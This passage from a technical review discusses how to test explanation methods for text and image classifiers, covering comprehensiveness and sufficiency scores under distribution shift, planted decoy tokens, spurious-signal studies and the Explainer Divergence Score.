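Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.55, a difference of 0.40. Removing the review's top words lowers its probability to 0.75, a drop of 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. The top words alone get 0.85, which is 0.30 above the empty text, so sufficiency is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The published figures average such results over several list lengths, and most of these studies use the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

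Chrysostomou and Aletras expected both scores to fall when they tested a model on an unfamiliar kind of text, because its predictions get worse there, but in many cases the scores rose. In the earlier Yelp example, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness and the random baseline both rose, and DeepLIFT's lead stayed at 0.04. Its ratio to the baseline seems to have fallen from about 1.3 to 1.2, though the published figures have too few decimals to be sure.

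The normalisation may explain part of the rise. If the classifier is less confident about an unfamiliar review and gives it a probability of only 0.75, the denominator shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20. Masking a few random words that lower the probability by 0.05 would then score 0.25 instead of 0.125, even though the words have the same effect.

Yelp is one of six training sets in the study, each with two unfamiliar test sets. F1 fell in all 12 tests, though once by only 0.1. DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose in eight, but its lead over random words rose in only three, stayed the same in two and fell in seven. For the model trained on IMDB, for example, comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.33 on SST and 0.26 on Yelp, while the lead fell from 0.09 to 0.06 and 0.05. Comparing with random words therefore corrects most of the misleading increases.

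An explanation method's lead over random words is not a reliable sign of a weaker model, because methods behave differently. Scaled attention had by far the highest scores in the study, and its lead rose in six of the 12 tests, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On some unfamiliar texts, DeepLIFT did no better than random words.

### Texts from later years

Texts can also become unfamiliar as language and topics change. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained BERT on older texts and tested it on texts from the same period and from two later ones. They used six datasets and eight explanation methods, and reported each score as a multiple of the random baseline.

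They found no consistent direction. The table shows the comprehensiveness of scaled attention on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | F1: same period, later, latest | Multiple of random baseline: same period, later, latest |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 2.95, 2.96, 3.08 |
| Reviews of digital music | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 2.71, 2.63, 2.52 |
| Fact-checked stories | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 2.85, 0.99, 1.06 |

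F1 and comprehensiveness fell together for the music reviews but moved in opposite directions for the news. For the fact-checked stories, the explanations went from nearly three times as good as random words to no better than random, while the classifier did about as well as before. The drop in explanation quality therefore didn't mean that the classifier had become worse.

The same study casts doubt on sufficiency as a measure. Zhao and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the top 20 percent of each text's tokens, chosen by different methods. On the news topics, DeepLIFT's tokens had lower sufficiency than random ones, yet a classifier trained on them reached an F1 of 86.7, compared with 89.1 for the full text. Tokens chosen by gradient multiplied by input had higher sufficiency, but the classifier trained on them reached only 81.5. The original model may have handled fragments badly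 because it had never seen any, even when they contained enough information to identify the topic. The researchers conclude that sufficiency is untrustworthy for both familiar and unfamiliar test texts.

### The same shift with a different way of training

Li and colleagues report that, on the datasets Chrysostomou and Aletras used, their REGEX models mostly scored higher on familiar texts than on unfamiliar ones. Their table of results is more mixed, and supports the claim better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. For REGEX models trained on SST, comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar texts with all five explanation methods.

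The models in the two studies were trained differently, so the results do not contradict each other. The change in direction is clearest for SST-trained models and the sufficiency of scaled attention.

| Model | F1: SST, IMDB, Yelp | Sufficiency: SST, IMDB, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.1, 84.3, 87.9 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.56 |
| REGEX | 89.7, 83.4, 87.8 | 0.68, 0.54, 0.51 |

The two models lose almost the same amount of F1 on the unfamiliar texts, but sufficiency rises for one and falls for the other. The direction of the change in sufficiency therefore depends on how the model was trained, not just on how much F1 it loses.

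Models that perform almost equally well can also have very different explanation scores. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary model had an F1 score of 96.9 and the REGEX model 96.1, but DeepLIFT's lead over random words in comprehensiveness was 0.04 for the ordinary model and 0.53 for the REGEX model. REGEX is meant to produce higher scores, so the increase is expected, but it would mislead anyone who used the score to choose between the two models.

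### New texts or a new model

The studies of distribution shift test one model on unfamiliar texts, so scores can rise or fall because the new texts are shorter, more repetitive or harder. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead compare different models on the same texts, with one model weakened by topic-restricted training, so differences between texts cannot explain the result.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested each model on the other models' datasets, so their results also allow a comparison of the second kind. Each group of three rows in the table shows three models on the same texts. Each lead is the method's comprehensiveness minus the comprehensiveness of random words.

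| Test texts | Trained on | F1 | Lead of DeepLIFT | Lead of scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| SST | IMDB | 85.8 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| SST | Yelp | 86.8 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 91.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | SST | 84.3 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 88.6 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | SST | 87.9 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 91.0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

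The model trained on the same kind of text always has the highest F1. DeepLIFT's lead clearly identifies that model only on the IMDB reviews. Scaled attention puts it ahead by just 0.01 on SST and IMDB, and on Yelp it ranks the three models in reverse order of F1, with a lead of 0.08 for the best model (F1 of 96.9) and 0.27 for the worst (87.9).

One possible reason is that comprehensiveness is higher for models that depend on few words. The Yelp model trained on 476,000 reviews and the SST model on 6,920 sentences. With more examples, a model can learn to use a wider range of words, which makes it a better classifier. It also lowers the model's comprehensiveness score, because other evidence remains when the most important words are masked. This supports Arras and colleagues' warning against comparing models by how they respond to deletion.

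With the ArXiv models, an experimenter could vary both the texts and the training. She would score explanations of the narrow and well-trained models on abstracts from the three subtopics the narrow model was trained on, then on abstracts from the rest of each subject. Suppose the explanations' lead over random words fell from 0.10 to 0.04 for the narrow model and from 0.10 to 0.08 for the well-trained one. The new texts alone would then account for about 0.02 of the narrow model's fall, and the narrow training for the other 0.04. She would still need to train each model with several seeds to tell whether the 0.04 was more than chance.

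## The case for planting a known fault instead

An experimenter who stops a classifier's training early knows the model is worse, but not which words it now misjudges. Some researchers therefore prefer to train a model with one specific fault, such as treating a certain word as proof that a review is positive, and check whether the explanations list that word. Sarpong and Commey note that this gives a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, something that human annotations of important words cannot provide. LIME's simulated-user experiment, which used ten artificial features, was an early test of this kind.

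### Four ways to test explanations by debugging

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, sort such tests into four setups.

| Setup | What the experimenter does | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Shows people a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations | People name the fault and distrust the model | The wolf and husky classifier |
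| Model comparison | Shows people explanations of a faulty model and a sound one | People choose the sound model | The two newsgroup classifiers |
| Identify and improve | Lets people reject words or features, then corrects the model | The corrected model does better on test data | The word clouds in *FIND* |
| Data contamination | Corrupts some training examples, for instance by flipping 10 percent of the labels | The explanations uncover the corrupted examples | Methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training examples |

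Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test compares models, but it doesn't quite fit the comparison Idahl and colleagues describe, which is between two models with similar validation performance, only one of which contains a known bug. Idahl and colleagues focus on models that are right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary performance measures already expose a model that is simply wrong. By that standard, the one-epoch Amazon model is a poor test case, since its lower accuracy shows up on any sample of labelled reviews. The narrow ArXiv model is a better one, because its weakness didn't show on validation abstracts from its own three subtopics.

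### A fault made from one word

Idahl and colleagues call a planted pattern a decoy, and recommend decoys that could occur naturally. An earlier study had inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, which produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". A reader would notice these decoys without the help of an explanation method. Idahl and colleagues instead took the SST film-review sentences and removed every negative one that contained "movie". The remaining sentences read normally, but "movie" occurs only in positive examples.

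Suppose a training set has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, and "movie" occurs in 40 of each. Removing the 40 negative ones leaves 960 sentences and makes "movie" a decoy for the positive class. The decoy's coverage, the share of sentences that contain it, is 40/960, or 4.2 percent. Its productivity, the share of those sentences that belong to their most common class, rises from 50 to 100 percent. If a classifier trained on these data labels "a dull, lifeless movie" positive because of the decoy, a correct explanation must list "movie" as the top evidence and should list "dull" and "lifeless" as counter-evidence. A sentence like "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a weaker test because the adjectives also support the positive label, and nobody knows how much the classifier relied on each word.

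The test works only if the model has learned the decoy. Idahl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on their altered data and found that it was right on only 47.5 percent of test sentences containing "movie", about what it would score by labelling them all positive. Fewer than 3.3 percent of the sentences contained the word, so someone who reads explanations of six random sentences has at least an 82 percent chance of not seeing it. Idahl and colleagues criticise experiments that show people only texts with the fault, because an engineer could not select those texts without already knowing what was wrong.

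A model may also ignore a planted feature if the original features predict the class just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) avoids this by reassigning labels, which weakens the link between the original features and the classes. The model then needs the planted feature to classify accurately.

### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed a planted-fault test for text classifiers. They added special tokens that did not occur in the original data and used three rules, of increasing difficulty, for how those tokens indicate the class. Under the simplest rule, one token indicates the class. Under the token-in-context rule, that token counts only if another special token is also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, two tokens appear together and whichever comes first indicates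 the class. The harder rules imitate a real problem, in which BERT models largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating like "3 out of 10", where no single word is enough on its own.

The researchers copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, labeled the copies according to the rule and added them to the original data, making the dataset 20 percent larger. They trained one model on the mixture and another on the original data alone, then tested both on texts that all contained the planted tokens. Every model trained on a mixture was at least 99.7 percent accurate, so it had learned the rule, while those trained on the original data all scored 50 percent, so nothing else in the test texts gave away the label.

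Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of an explanation's top *k* tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number of tokens in the rule. The table shows their results for IMDB film reviews.

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
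| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Most methods easily found a single planted token, but their success at this did not predict how well they would find two. The best method also depended on the model. Using the length of the gradient worked extremely well on BERT, but on the LSTM it missed about half the planted tokens under the harder rules. A small change, averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length, reduced the single-token score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

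The gradient's length worked well at finding the planted token on BERT, but in Zafar and colleagues' results it did not separate trained models from those with untrained heads. A method can therefore be very good at finding a single decisive word and still miss a general lack of training. LIME almost always found a planted token, so it probably scored near zero in the 2019 comparison because the weakened models had no dominant bad word to find, although those networks had a different design from the ones tested here.

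On ordinary texts, the planted models also lost little accuracy, an average of at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset, compared with 9 points for the one-epoch Amazon model. A planted fault tests whether an explanation can reveal a problem that accuracy scores don't show, rather than whether it can reveal lower accuracy.

### When the user does not know the fault

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but an engineer usually does not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would still help the engineer. They used image classifiers that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. In the training images for one class, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

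To check whether a model relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with it, added the signal, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. If 180 of 200 switched, for example, the model's spurious score would be 0.90. They called a model faulty if this score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

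They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

| Heat maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
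| Faulty and sound models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's maps highlighted the tag, so they could help someone who already suspected that the model relied on it. But the sound model's maps also highlighted the tag, though that model did not use it. For dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better on the sound model (0.76) than on the faulty one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a good model. The methods also failed to locate the blurred background in the X-rays of hands, where the similarity was at most 0.21 even for models that relied on it.

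The last row simulates a user who does not know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. High similarity would mean that nothing in the faulty model's maps could alert her. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown fault, but these figures only weakly support that. By their own rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so the two models' maps looked quite different with three of the four methods. Whether the fault caused this is unclear, because none of the measures compares two sound models that differ only in seed.

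Their user study is more informative. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
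|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies, such as the tag, so someone has to think of the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. The result is somewhat better by the standard of a model-comparison test. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated it no lower than the sound one. These explanations may therefore have helped people rank the models, even though they did not lead people to reject the faulty one.

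False alarms are easier to control if the experimenter knows what normal explanations look like. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that use an image and a text together, and flags a prediction if its reliance on either is unusual compared with a reference set. A planted line beginning "Site:" raised the text's average share of the attribution from 41.2 to 72.9 percent. At a strict threshold, the method flagged 73.8 percent of the cases with a planted text signal and none of the clean inputs. Nobody had to specify the signal in advance, but the method worked only because the planted line shifted the model's reliance from the image to the text, which can't happen in a classifier that reads only text.

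### Telling faulty models from sound ones by their explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are too hard to interpret to support their conclusion. They simulated ideal heat maps and maps of pure noise, and scored both using the comparison for images without the planted signal. The ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished between them.

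Their alternative is to ask how accurately a program can tell, from a single explanation, whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a signal, such as a small square, a stripe or noise, and add it to the training images of one class.
2. Train 100 models on the altered images and 100 on clean ones, each from different starting weights, and check that only those in the first group rely on the signal.
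3. Reserve 30 models of each kind for the final test.
4. Run new images through randomly chosen models from the other 140 and explain each prediction.
5. Train a separate classifier, the judge, to recognise from the explanation alone whether the model was faulty.
6. Test the judge on explanations from the 60 reserved models, using images it has not seen.

The judge's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is chance, whatever type of explanation the judge reads, so the scores for heat maps and for lists of training examples are directly comparable. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal judge, the average loss in bits would be

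*L* = 1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty and sound models. It is 0 if the two groups of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real judges were often not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The tests of Integrated Gradients used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. In the table, "unaffected images" are images without the signal, from classes that never had it in training.

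| Planted signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the 3D shapes, the judge was almost always right, even about unaffected images. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heat maps for those images that would alert a person. The explanations therefore contained much information about the fault that people could not use. This is compatible with the failure of Adebayo and colleagues' participants.

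The result is also less useful to an engineer than it sounds, because someone with one suspect model has no labelled collection like the one the judge learned from. The judge was trained on the explanations of 140 models, each labelled faulty or sound. All the faulty models had the same fault, which was unknown only in that nobody had described it to the judge.

### The same procedure for an underfitted classifier

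The procedure doesn't require a fault that anyone can name, so it could be applied to the weakened models of 2019. An experimenter could train 100 networks on the Amazon reviews until their validation loss settles, saving a copy of each after its first epoch. At eight epochs per network, this would take 800 passes through the training set, which is feasible for such small networks. She would have to use both copies of a network to train the judge or both to test it, or the judge might recognise the network instead of the lack of training. For the abstracts, she would train 100 networks on broad data and 100 on narrow topics.

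The judge could succeed for uninteresting reasons. Well-trained networks may give larger class scores, and since LRP's attributions add up to the score, their total could reveal which model produced them. Rescaling every explanation to the same total would prevent this, as would giving the judge only the three fragments that participants saw. Training another judge on just the predicted class and its probability would show how much the explanation adds.

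A judge given only the three fragments, like a language model asked to compare the lists, could show whether they contained a difference that the participants missed. But a high score would not show that the weakened model's evidence was worse. The judge might learn that one-epoch models list "great" more often, and that word is a good reason to call a review positive.

### Added words and missing words

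A planted fault gives the explanation something extra to show, whereas underfitting may mean the model gives too little weight to something important. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that attributions handle these two situations very differently. Their test planted a known change in the text, not a fault in the model. It used GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a network that converts the language model's internal activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A small classifier predicted sentiment from these features, and attribution methods scored each feature's importance to its prediction.

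For the insertions, Xie and Al-Moubayed added "it was" followed by a sentiment word to neutral sentences. For the deletions, they removed the sentiment word from SST-2 sentences that had exactly one. They then checked whether the attributions were higher for features the edit had changed than for randomly chosen ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so chance is 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

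The deletions did affect the language model's output. The difference between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletion pairs, compared with 70 percent of the insertion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Another possible reason is that attributions for the shortened sentence describe the features active in it, which no longer include those for the missing word.

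If word attributions behave the same way, a method could pass every planted-word test and still fail on an underfitted model. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiment used one small model and scored internal features instead of words.

### Faults without a name

Planting a fault gives a test a clear right answer but makes the model's weakness much less like an ordinary one. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted decided the class of almost every text that contained them. The one-epoch Amazon model's extra errors probably came from small errors in how it weighed many words and phrases. No one can list the words and phrases that a correct explanation of such a model should contain.

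Some real models do have faults that researchers can name. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for them automatically in *UNMASK*. A language model proposes surface patterns that a program can check for in any text, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a class. In one collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" was present. That does not prove that a classifier uses the word, so another language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated class falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. On the sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Researchers could test explanation methods on these confirmed faults, which nobody planted.

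The search found no pattern that the sentiment classifiers exploited. It may have missed some, since it can find only patterns that the language model proposes and a program can check. But the result is consistent with the view that sentiment classifiers go wrong mainly in how they weigh ordinary words against one another. If so, a planted token is a poor substitute for the one-epoch model's faults.
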